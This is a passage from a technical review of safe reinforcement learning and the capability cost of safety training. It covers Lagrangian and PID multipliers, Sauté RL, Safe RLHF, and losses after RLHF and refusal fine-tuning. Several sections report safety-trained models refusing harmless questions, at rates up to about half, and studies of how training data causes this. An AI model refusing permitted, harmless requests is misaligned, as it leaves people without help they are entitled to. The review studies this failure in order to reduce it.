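Stooke and colleagues applied the rule to PPO, using a network with 512 units per layer and a memory component. They compared it with an ordinary multiplier on four tasks: PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, CarButton1 with 50, DoggoGoal2 with 50 and DoggoButton1 with 200. For each task they tried a wide range of $K_I$ with $K_P$ at 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged four runs per setting.

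With the ordinary multiplier, raising $K_I$ made the swings in cost smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it eventually reduced the return. On DoggoButton1, a high $K_I$ made λ swing between extremes, so at many updates the robot was learning almost entirely from cost or almost entirely from reward. With a proportional term and a moderate $K_I$, λ stayed fairly steady and the robot could improve its return at every update. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

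A plot of final return against total violations on DoggoGoal2 shows that the ordinary multiplier could reach a high return with many violations or a lower return with few. Adding the proportional term produced high return with relatively few violations, which the ordinary multiplier did not achieve at any $K_I$. The robot, task and network were the same, so the return lost in avoiding violations with the ordinary multiplier was part of the learner's gap.

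The safety axis on this plot is unusual, however. It adds up the overspending at every update k of training:

$$\sum_k \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big)_+.$$

Two runs can end with identical policies but very different total violations. A run that exceeds the budget by 20 for 500 updates before settling at it scores 10,000, and one that never exceeds it scores zero. The result shows better behavior during training, but is only weak evidence of a better final policy. A developer who trains in simulation and deploys only the last policy may not care about behavior during training. But when a robot learns in a real warehouse, violations during training do real damage, so Stooke and colleagues define the problem with a cost limit that applies at every update. This requirement is stricter than the one in F(d), and can have a larger unavoidable tax.

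The good results with Doggo also do not mean that PID control solved the 2019 benchmark, in which PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward with this robot, because the PID experiments used cost limits two to eight times as high and a larger network with memory.

### A budget for every episode

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, compared ordinary and PID multipliers, both with TRPO, and found no significant difference in performance even after considerable tuning. Training was somewhat steadier with PID, which is compatible with the results of Stooke and colleagues. Both papers suggest that PID control mainly improves the course of training rather than the final performance.

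The comparison is also a weak test, because the constraint hardly mattered in two of the three tasks. In these simplified Safety Gym tasks, the Point or Car robot starts in a random place and drives to a goal beside a fixed unsafe region. Sootla and colleagues set the budget equal to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so the multiplier had almost nothing to correct. In the third task, a robot arm had a budget of 10 and an unconstrained cost of 18.15. PID had a lower average cost than the ordinary multiplier (5.68 against 6.44) and a lower 99th percentile (10.94 against 14.85), with almost the same task score, but neither method had converged.

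Sootla and colleagues were mainly testing their own method, Sauté, which replaces the multiplier. It tracks the share of the robot's budget that is left, z, and includes it in the state the network receives. This share starts at 1, and a step that uses c of a budget d lowers it by c/d. Once z drops below zero, the robot gets a fixed low score at every step instead of its normal reward. Sauté is a wrapper around the simulator, so it works with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

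The table gives the results for the Car robot, with costs measured during training. The CVaR method uses a multiplier to limit the average cost of the worst episodes.

| Method | Task score | Average cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained TRPO | 2.96 | 19.88 | 68 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 2.91 | 16.65 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 83 |
| CVaR multiplier | 2.72 | 1.02 | 39 |
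| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 |

Sauté cut the average cost by 99% compared with the unconstrained robot and scored 5% lower on the task. The difference of 0.15 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.45 in both scores. Sauté's task score was 3% lower than the PID multiplier's.

The ordinary and PID multipliers limit the average cost, so a robot may incur a cost of 52 in some episodes and none in the rest. Sauté aims to keep every episode within the budget. Any policy that does so also meets the average limit, so the best return under Sauté's rule can't be higher than under the average limit, and it may be lower. At a budget of about 20, the average limit imposed practically no tax on this task, since the unconstrained robot already met it. Sauté gave up 0.15 for the stricter guarantee, and a better learner might give up less.

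A limit on the average can also hide unequal treatment of different situations. When Sootla and colleagues had robots balance a double pendulum, CPO and the ordinary multiplier met the limit by pursuing the task unsafely from some starting positions and staying very safe from others.

Access to the remaining budget also mattered. In the pendulum task, a version of Sauté that kept the bad score but hid z from the network left much of the budget unused and did much worse at the task. Without z, the network had no way to detect when most of the budget was gone, so it had to be careful all the time. This loss came from the policy class, and adding z as an input removed it. In a simpler task where episodes always started near the same position, hiding z did little harm, presumably because the robot could estimate how much of the budget it had used.

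Sauté doesn't prevent violations while the robot is still learning. How well it works also depends on the size of the bad score. In the pendulum task, where normal scores per step were between 0 and 1, raising that size from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that went over budget, but the number went back up at values of 10,000 and above.

### Later controllers

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, found that λ still oscillated with an ordinary PID controller. An unsafe robot with a tight budget builds up a large total of violations early on, and that total takes a long time to shrink. They replaced it with a weighted average in which older violations count less. By their formula, though, this average is zero once the cost has stayed at the budget for a while, so λ stays positive only if the cost settles slightly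 above the budget.

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) keeps the full total and smooths the input to the proportional term, so λ reacts less to noise. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers another cause of abrupt changes. For a fixed policy and a capped λ, the exact response is to set λ to zero when the cost is below the budget and to its maximum when the cost is above it. Adding a penalty on λ² makes the response gradual. With that penalty alone, λ is again zero at the budget, so it can also leave a small permanent violation.

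*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering technique that estimates the effect of everything other than λ on the cost and tries to cancel it. The method also tightens the budget gradually. If the cost starts steady at 100, the final budget is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1, the target is still about 80 after 10 units of training time and reaches 28 after 50.

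ADRC is closer to PID than the ADRC paper's description of PID as a special case suggests. Its update formula consists of proportional, integral and derivative terms applied to the moving target, plus a correction for the target's acceleration. If the target stayed fixed at d, any one setting of the ADRC controller would be an ordinary PID controller. ADRC adds the gradual budget and an automatic way to choose the strengths of the three terms, and both seem to help. With PPO on RacecarGoal, where a robot car drives to goals among hazards, 33% of training episodes went over the limit with the full method, compared with 65% without the gradual budget, 54% without the automatic adjustment, and 79% with the PID baseline.

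In the larger comparison on the same task, which averaged five runs, the benefit depended on the learning algorithm. DDPG and TD3 are algorithms that reuse old experience.

| Algorithm | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

(Percentages are training episodes over the limit. The paper's figures for some tasks with the Car robot conflict with each other, but those for RacecarGoal agree.)

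When the constraint applies to the average cost, a lower share of violating episodes is not necessarily progress. A robot whose average cost equals the budget satisfies the constraint, even though it exceeds the budget in many episodes. An easy way to lower the share is to keep the average cost below the budget, but this may reduce the return. This may have happened with Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit. With TRPO, switching from PID to ADRC cut violating episodes from 39% to under 1% and halved the average cost, from 24.4 to 12.0, but the reward fell by 25%. With PPO, the same switch lowered the reward by 15%. On Swimmer, a snake-like robot, the final policy with TRPO and ADRC got 26% more reward than with PID at a slightly lower cost, which is clear evidence of a learner's gap in the PID version. The Hopper robots differ in safety, so their difference in reward could come from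 the task, the learner or both.

### How sensitive return is to the price

A developer can avoid oscillation by fixing λ, but then has to find the right value. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained robots with a range of multipliers on eight safety tasks and plotted return against cost. The results were highly sensitive to λ, and how much a cost limit restricted the robot depended on where it was set.

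*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, on agents that adapt to a new task from their recent experience without changing their weights. For each task, the researchers looked for the multiplier with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return. They chose 0.3 for DarkRoom and 1 for PointGoal. No tested value qualified in CarGoal, so they used 0.3, which came closest. That could mean that safety in CarGoal requires giving up a lot of return, that the agents were poor at driving safely, or that the right multiplier was below 0.3.

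Some of this sensitivity comes only from the units of measurement. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right λ ten times as large. A controller with unchanged settings then responds ten times too weakly. To correct this, they rescaled the cost part of each update to be as large as the reward part at λ = 1. Training on PointGoal1 then followed nearly the same course whether they divided rewards by 10, left them alone or multiplied them by 10.

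An adaptive multiplier has its own settings, including the starting value of λ and its learning rate. In the documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, *Lagrangian Methods* warns that high values of either can lead to low reward, while low values can lead to constraint violations. A poor return from a single choice of these settings is therefore weak evidence of what the task allows.

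### Quadratic penalties, barriers and trust regions

The augmented Lagrangian method keeps λ and adds a quadratic penalty for missing the budget. In its simplest form, the learner maximizes

$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\,(J_C - d)^2,$$

where κ sets the strength of the new penalty. Stooke and colleagues noticed that this produces almost the same friction as their proportional term. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) makes the connection its main result, and *SPPID* (2026) extends it to full PID control. The oldest remedy for oscillation, from 1969, and one of the newer ones therefore work in much the same way.

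The quadratic term can also yield solutions that an ordinary multiplier never selects. For the delivery robot that cannot randomize, no λ made the detour the top-scoring route, although its reward of 6.5 was the best within the budget. With κ = 8 and λ = 2.5, the detour scores highest at 6.5, compared with 6.375 for the slow route and 5.875 for the fast route. The developer recovers the missing half point of reward without changing the robot or the task.

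A barrier method takes a different approach and makes the penalty grow without limit as the cost approaches the budget. The learner maximizes

$$J_R + \frac{1}{t}\log(d - J_C),$$

where a larger t gives a sharper barrier. This always leaves some of the budget unspent. For the two-route robot that can randomize, the best p is 0.25 − 1/(4t), and the return is 1/t below the true optimum of 7. With t = 2, the robot takes the fast route only one time in eight and earns 6.5. That extra tax of half a point comes entirely from the barrier, and it shrinks as t rises. Stooke and colleagues mention a further difficulty, that barrier methods usually assume a policy that is already within the budget. The logarithm is undefined for one that isn't, which is a problem for a robot that starts with random behaviour or has noisy cost estimates.

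Trust-region methods such as CPO calculate a new penalty at every update. They keep no running total and so avoid the quarter-cycle lag, but each penalty depends on an estimate of how a small change in the policy will affect the cost. The benchmark paper *GUARD* (2023) found that methods of this kind tended to keep nearly as much reward as unconstrained learning but became unsafe on complicated robots. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall but struggled to earn reward with robot arms. A group of methods that the paper calls hierarchical did well on both reward and safety with the arms, but had trouble staying safe with a four-legged robot.

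### Pricing harmful answers

Language models can have cost budgets too. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains two scoring models on human judgments. One gives each answer a reward r for helpfulness and the other a cost c for harmfulness. The language model then learns to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \le \tau,$$

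where τ is the budget for average harmfulness.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective without changing the language model's weights. As in the calculation by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the best policy for a fixed λ reweights the starting model's answers, here by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$. The average cost of this policy never rises as λ increases, so a simple search can find the λ at which the cost equals τ. The search uses answers sampled from the starting model on a small set of prompts. Because no policy is being trained in response to λ, there is no feedback loop that could oscillate.

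Suppose a model gives two answers to a prompt equally often, a harmful one with a reward of 2 and a harm score of 1, and a safe one with a reward of 1 and a harm score of 0. If β = 1 and the limit on average harm is τ = 0.25, the right value of λ is about 2.1. The best policy then gives the harmful answer a quarter of the time, and the average reward is 1.25. At λ = 4, it gives the harmful answer 5% of the time and the average reward falls to 1.05. This further loss of reward is unnecessary if an average harm of 0.25 was acceptable. If it wasn't, the developer should have set a lower τ.

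Chittepu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B with best-of-N sampling, scoring each candidate answer by r − λc. When λ was below its calibrated value, the answers exceeded the harm budget, and when it was above, they met the budget but lost more helpfulness than necessary. For Llama, raising λ from the calibrated 0.6 to 2.0 made the answers only marginally less harmful but noticeably less helpful, as rated by separate scoring models on 1,024 test prompts. A developer who had tried only λ = 2.0 would have overestimated the alignment tax.

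GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that rated the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, gave similar ratings whether the multiplier was zero, at its calibrated value or above it. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was mixing the two qualities, and they recommend the scoring models for measuring the tradeoff. That explanation is reasonable, but the scoring models could also be picking up differences that matter little to a reader. Without human ratings of the same answers, it is hard to know how much less useful the higher multiplier made them.

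Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best overall under both kinds of judge, ahead of best-of-N with the calibrated λ. Finding the right λ therefore doesn't close the whole gap between the two methods. A developer who only selects among the starting model's answers can still lose helpfulness that training the weights would have kept.

Like the multipliers in Safety Gym, these methods limit only the average cost. Chittepu and colleagues point to newer, stricter versions of Safe RLHF. One requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and another constrains the whole distribution of harm across answers.

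## Capability losses measured after RLHF and safety training

Language models' test scores often fall after RLHF or safety training, sometimes by more than half. Comparing scores before and after can't separate losses caused by the safety behaviour itself from the ordinary side effects of training a network on something new. Researchers have undone many of the losses by changing the training data while keeping the target behaviour the same.

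### InstructGPT and pretraining updates

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI used these answers for supervised fine-tuning. In the RLHF stage that followed, contractors ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI adjusted the model using PPO, one of the algorithms in the Safety Gym tests.

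In this training, "alignment" mostly meant following instructions in a way the contractors liked, and safety was a small part of it. The contractors put helpfulness first when they ranked answers, and the finished model still gave advice on stealing from a grocery store. Refusals therefore probably explain little of the drop in its scores.

To limit the losses, Ouyang and colleagues developed a variant called PPO-ptx, which keeps practising on the original pretraining text during reinforcement learning. It adds one term to the usual RLHF objective,

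$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}[\log \pi(x)],$$

where γ sets the weight of the pretraining text. They used eight pretraining samples for every practice answer, which doubled the training time. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters and no worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
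| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 |
| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| French to English translation | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

On HellaSwag, PPO lost almost 4 points and PPO-ptx more than recovered them. Contractors liked the answers of the two models about equally, so the recipe caused this loss. (The models were not equally well aligned in every respect. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative was 75% with PPO and 69% with PPO-ptx.)

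On DROP, by contrast, the supervised model had already lost 11.7 of the 14.5 points that separate GPT-3 from the PPO model, and PPO-ptx ended up roughly level with the supervised model. Most of the loss seems to have come before reinforcement learning, and further training on pretraining text did not reverse it. The split is approximate because the PPO runs started from a different supervised model, which was trained for fewer passes over the sample answers, with some pretraining text mixed in.

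The DROP result also depends on the prompt. With four worked examples, the supervised model scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3's 35.27, so it could evidently still do the task once it had seen the form of an answer. With the same examples, the PPO model scored 27.78 and PPO-ptx 33.34. In this version of the test, the loss came with reinforcement learning, and PPO-ptx recovered about three quarters of the drop from GPT-3's score.

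Part of the loss without examples may come from wordier answers. DROP scores an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", a correct nine-word sentence that contains those three words scores about 0.5. Ouyang and colleagues did not report whether this caused the drop. Either way, following instructions doesn't require a model to read passages less accurately, so the task is unlikely to account for the points that PPO-ptx did not recover.

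A stronger KL penalty worked less well than the pretraining text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the penalty to 100 times its usual value did not restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it substantially reduced the reward. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, whereas pretraining text involves skills that those prompts don't require.

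### The Safety Tax experiments

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a requirement more clearly about safety, refusing harmful requests. They mainly studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by training the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct on long worked solutions. They used supervised fine-tuning to train it further on one of two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions and safe answers. In DirectRefusal, the thinking before every answer is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the thinking runs to several paragraphs and varies with the question. Both runs made five passes over the data.

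| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

(AIME24 and MATH500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.)

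DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, to below that of the chat model s1.1-32B was derived from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and left nearly a third of the answers harmful. On these numbers alone, both results could lie on a single frontier where more safety means lower accuracy.

Results for two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO32B, fit that pattern less well. Both were built on the same Qwen model, and Huang and colleagues tested them only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. But SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score by 8 points while its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%, so that loss was not a trade-off for safety. The 8 points amount to 16 of 198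 questions, however, and chance could account for some of them.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so the text was already familiar to it. They also conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but they used only two datasets and one set of training settings.

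### Lost skill, shorter thinking or refusal

A model may score lower in mathematics after safety training because it has lost the skill, because it still has the skill but stops thinking too early, or because it refuses to answer. DirectRefusal could easily cause early stopping. Every example trains the model to end its thinking after one sentence, and none contains a question that needs more, so nothing in the data limits the habit to harmful questions. If the model then stops early on a competition problem that normally takes it pages of working, it will often get the answer wrong, even if it could still produce the working.

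Huang and colleagues did not measure answer length or how often the model refused harmless questions, so their scores can't distinguish these explanations. One pair of transcripts offers a hint. When asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, the original s1.1-32B found one after a long search. After SafeChain training, the model concluded that no direct equivalent existed. The paper abridges both transcripts, omitting 731 words of the original model's thinking but only 211 words of the trained model's.

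A researcher could find out whether the model lost its mathematical skill in training by counting the words in its reasoning on each problem, checking the wrong answers for refusals, and making the model continue when it would otherwise stop early. If accuracy recovers with longer reasoning, the model still had the skill.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence for skipped thinking. Zhang and colleagues trained four reasoning models on 1,000 safe answers to harmful prompts, plus 100 harmless questions with ordinary answers. In one version of the data, each refusal had an empty thinking section and a fixed apology as its answer. After training on this version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, but its score on programming problems rose slightly. Qwen3-14B's programming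 score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, but its MATH500 score fell by less than 2 points. A general loss of reasoning ability should have hurt both subjects in both models. It looks more like each model learned to skip its thinking on certain kinds of question, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Thinking less may also make a model slightly safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3 models, whose thinking can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes. The share rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, where the difference could be chance. If safety training shortens a model's thinking, this could explain part of both the safety gain and the loss of accuracy.

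### The same refusals in different words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on the smaller s1.1-7B and changed only the text of the answers. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the thinking and the refusals in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the instructions, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the remaining rewrites.

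| Training data for s1.1-7B | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before any safety training, the model's average accuracy was 57.8% and it gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts. Rewriting DirectRefusal therefore recovered 30 of the 39 accuracy points lost and lowered safety by about 3 points, so most of the loss came from the learner.

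Xie and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the difference between the training text and what the model would have written itself. In their results, models whose answers to mathematics problems had drifted further from the original model's had lost more accuracy. With DirectRefusal, the effect of familiarity is hard to separate from that of length, since rewriting may also have turned one line of thinking into several. R1-ACT is more informative because its original examples already include thinking in three steps, in which the model works out what the question asks, assesses the harm and then plans a response. Training on these examples still cut accuracy to 21.1%, so including reasons in refusals does not always prevent the loss. Rewriting the examples doubled that accuracy with no change in average safety.

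The size of these losses is uncertain, partly because the tests capped thinking and answer at a combined 5,000 tokens. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 57.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size. The long answers from s1.1-7B may have hit the cap. If so, training that shortens answers could raise scores on one test while lowering them on another.

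In the larger s1.1-32B, rewriting DirectRefusal recovered 13 of 21 lost points. But the model answered one set of adversarial prompts safely only 82.0% of the time, compared with 91.6% after training on the original text, so part of the recovery may have come from trading safety for capability.

### Safety training with little loss of reasoning

Zhang and colleagues found much smaller losses whenever the refusals included some reasoning. The table shows average accuracy in mathematics and programming for their two largest models, and the share of attacks that led to a harmful answer.

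| Thinking in the safety data | Qwen3-14B accuracy | Qwen3-14B attack success | DeepSeek 32B accuracy | DeepSeek 32B attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 80.0% | 60.0% | 73.5% | 52.0% |
| Empty | 66.8% | 1.3% | 54.4% | 26.7% |
| Short | 77.0% | 12.7% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| Checklist of eight kinds of harm | 79.0% | 2.7% | 74.8% | 2.7% |
| Long | 76.6% | 6.7% | 73.4% | 3.3% |

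For the DeepSeek model, all three kinds of reasoned refusal produced a safer and more accurate model than refusals with empty thinking. For Qwen3-14B, the checklist kept accuracy 12 points higher than empty thinking did, with attack success only 1.4 points higher, so nearly all the accuracy lost with empty thinking was avoidable. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost between 2 and 5 points of accuracy with the three kinds of reasoned refusal in the table.

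The checklist is brief and repetitive, much like DirectRefusal, so a formulaic style alone can't explain the large losses in the other experiments. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, probably contributed. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues got the best balance at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while *Safety Tax* and Xie and colleagues used a rate ten times as high for full fine-tuning. Higher rates made the model worse at reasoning and also easier to attack, which means the training damaged the model instead of trading capability for safety.

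Huang and colleagues left open whether their result would hold for reinforcement learning. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward thinking that identifies harmful intent, answers that agree with the thinking, and refusals that offer constructive advice. They also mixed mathematics and programming problems into the training, and removed the part of each safety update that would directly oppose progress on those problems. The average capability score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%, while its average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. In a 14-billion-parameter model, capability rose from 73.4% to 73.8%.

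Sun and colleagues describe the method as effectively eliminating the safety tax, but some losses don't show in the average. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without the mathematics and programming problems in training, it fell to 30.1%, so practice on those problems offset part of the loss. Their derivation defines the tax of each update by comparing it with an update on reasoning problems alone, which is the right comparison because a model trained only on those problems might have improved. Their main results instead compare the trained model with the starting model.

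Papers on other methods also report small losses. *AdvChain* (2025) trains models on examples of thinking that include hesitation and correction, and in two models, mathematics and programming scores changed by no more than 2 points. Latif and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with only 30 different prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and report that it became safer and largely kept its accuracy in mathematics.

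### Refusals of harmless questions

Safety training can leave a model's mathematics scores intact but make it refuse more harmless questions, a loss that reasoning tests don't measure. One version of the 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained refused 48% of harmless questions that look dangerous, compared with 5% before the safety training. Adding harmless questions of this kind to the training cut the refusal rate to 22%, but lowered the average score on two safety tests from 99.0% to 96.1%.

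Zhang and colleagues also found that refusals can change separately from reasoning. When they left the 100 harmless questions out of the training data, their 7-billion-parameter model refused up to 54.7% of harmless test questions, yet it reasoned about as well as before. Including them reduced refusals to 12% or less but raised attack success from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%. Some of this trade-off could come from the task rather than the learner, if certain requests are harmful from one user and innocent from another.

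The wording of the training data also matters. Xie and colleagues read their models' refusals of harmless questions and found stock phrases from the safety data, such as DirectRefusal's "I should not answer this question". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on a bare statement of refusal with training on only the reasons for refusing. Training on the reasons alone led to the fewest mistaken refusals of any format tested, possibly by a wide margin, at comparable safety. Answers that combined the two were the longest but produced mistaken refusals at a rate closer to that of the bare statements, so length doesn't explain the difference. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) likewise identifies shortcuts based on formatting and vocabulary as an important cause of excessive refusals and lost capability.

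### The missing control

Almost any further training can cause some catastrophic forgetting. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples made attacks on them succeed more than 52% of the time, even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with safety. Training a model to refuse may weaken its mathematical ability for the same general reason.

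To test for this, researchers need a second copy of the model that trains on harmless questions, with the same number of examples, length of answers, number of passes and learning rate. With A for accuracy, the measured loss then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{safety}} = [A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{harmless}}] + [A_{\text{harmless}} - A_{\text{safety}}].$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 63% to 32% after training on one-line refusals, and to 40% after training on one-line answers to harmless questions. Fine-tuning on short answers then accounts for 23 of the 31 lost points, and the safety content for the other 8. Better data might eliminate even that 8-point loss.

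Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues reported such a control for their capability scores. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of ordinary language tasks, but they judged those models by contractors' ratings and left them out of the table of test scores. Xie and colleagues varied the wording of the refusals, and Zhang and colleagues varied the thinking. Their results show that the format of the data matters, but not how much harm the same format would do without safety content. Sun and colleagues and Latif and colleagues changed the training method or removed parts of it, and *AdvChain* compares each model's capabilities only with those of its starting point.

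Research on the opposite problem, in which harmless fine-tuning weakens safety, offers a useful model for the missing experiment. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines whether the content of the training data or the training process itself causes this loss. The researchers had a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, write new answers to the questions in a standard dataset. Training the model on its own answers damaged safety much less than training it on the dataset's answers, which suggests that unfamiliar text is the main cause. Xie and colleagues found much the same when they measured damage to reasoning.

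The same design would work for the safety tax. The model and someone else would each answer the same harmless questions, in both short and long forms. This would not take much computing power, since Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal run on s1.1-32B took ten minutes on eight GPUs.

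## Changing how the language model is updated

Developers can also keep the safety goal as it is and change how training alters the network's weights.

### Mixing the weights from before and after RLHF

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared many remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They first trained it on ordinary chatbot conversations, then used RLHF to make it more helpful and harmless. In each round of RLHF, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-reward answer to each prompt. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores for common-sense questions rose at first, then fell.

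The remedy that worked best was model averaging. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ₁ for the weights after it, the mixed model has the weights

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

This takes no further training, so a developer can try many values of α cheaply.

All the basic remedies reduced the losses but also reduced the reward, so Lin and colleagues compared whole tradeoff curves. Averaging had a better curve than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping RLHF early, penalizing changes to the weights or outputs, and low-rank updates. With PPO, it also beat a stronger KL penalty. Replay, the idea behind PPO-ptx, did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Replay used up to 1.6 billion tokens of pretraining text, four times the amount of alignment data. That is about 0.1% of the 1.2 trillion tokens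 in the original pretraining, so the replayed text may have contained very few examples of some skills.

When Lin and colleagues averaged the old and new models' weights in only the first 8 of 26 layers and left the rest as they were after RLHF, both the reward and the task scores went up. The model could therefore have done better on both than it did after ordinary RLHF. A developer could also get a compromise by sending each prompt to the old or the new model at random, but the average reward would never exceed that of the better model.

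They explain this with a simplified classifier that relies on n weak clues, each of which can fail. If two models use different clues for similar tasks, their average can draw on all 2n. If they share $n_o$ clues, the average performs like a model with $2n^2/(n+n_o)$ clues. With 100 clues each, that is 200 clues if they share none, 133 if they share 50, and 100 if they share all. In this theory, averaging doesn't help when the tasks are unrelated. The early layers of a language model may benefit most because they represent words in ways useful for nearly every task.

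The layer-by-layer version, heterogeneous model averaging, divides the network into three blocks and gives each its own α. It holds the mean of the three values fixed and picks the combination that makes the RLHF model's best answers most likely. It improved on ordinary averaging with all three RLHF algorithms tested. Six or nine blocks worked slightly less well, probably because the extra α values overfitted the reward.

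Lin and colleagues also applied averaging to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model that other researchers had trained with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. GPT-4 preferred its answers to a reference model's 9.3% of the time, up from 8.1%. The comparison leaves out the model's scores before DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the alignment tax the averaging recovered.

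The recommended α of 0.2 is surprising because, by the formula, it makes the mixed model 80% the pre-RLHF model. Either most of the weight change in RLHF was unnecessary, or the paper reverses the meaning of α in places. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some tax remains and suggest that future work look for a theoretical lower bound.

### Null-space policy optimization

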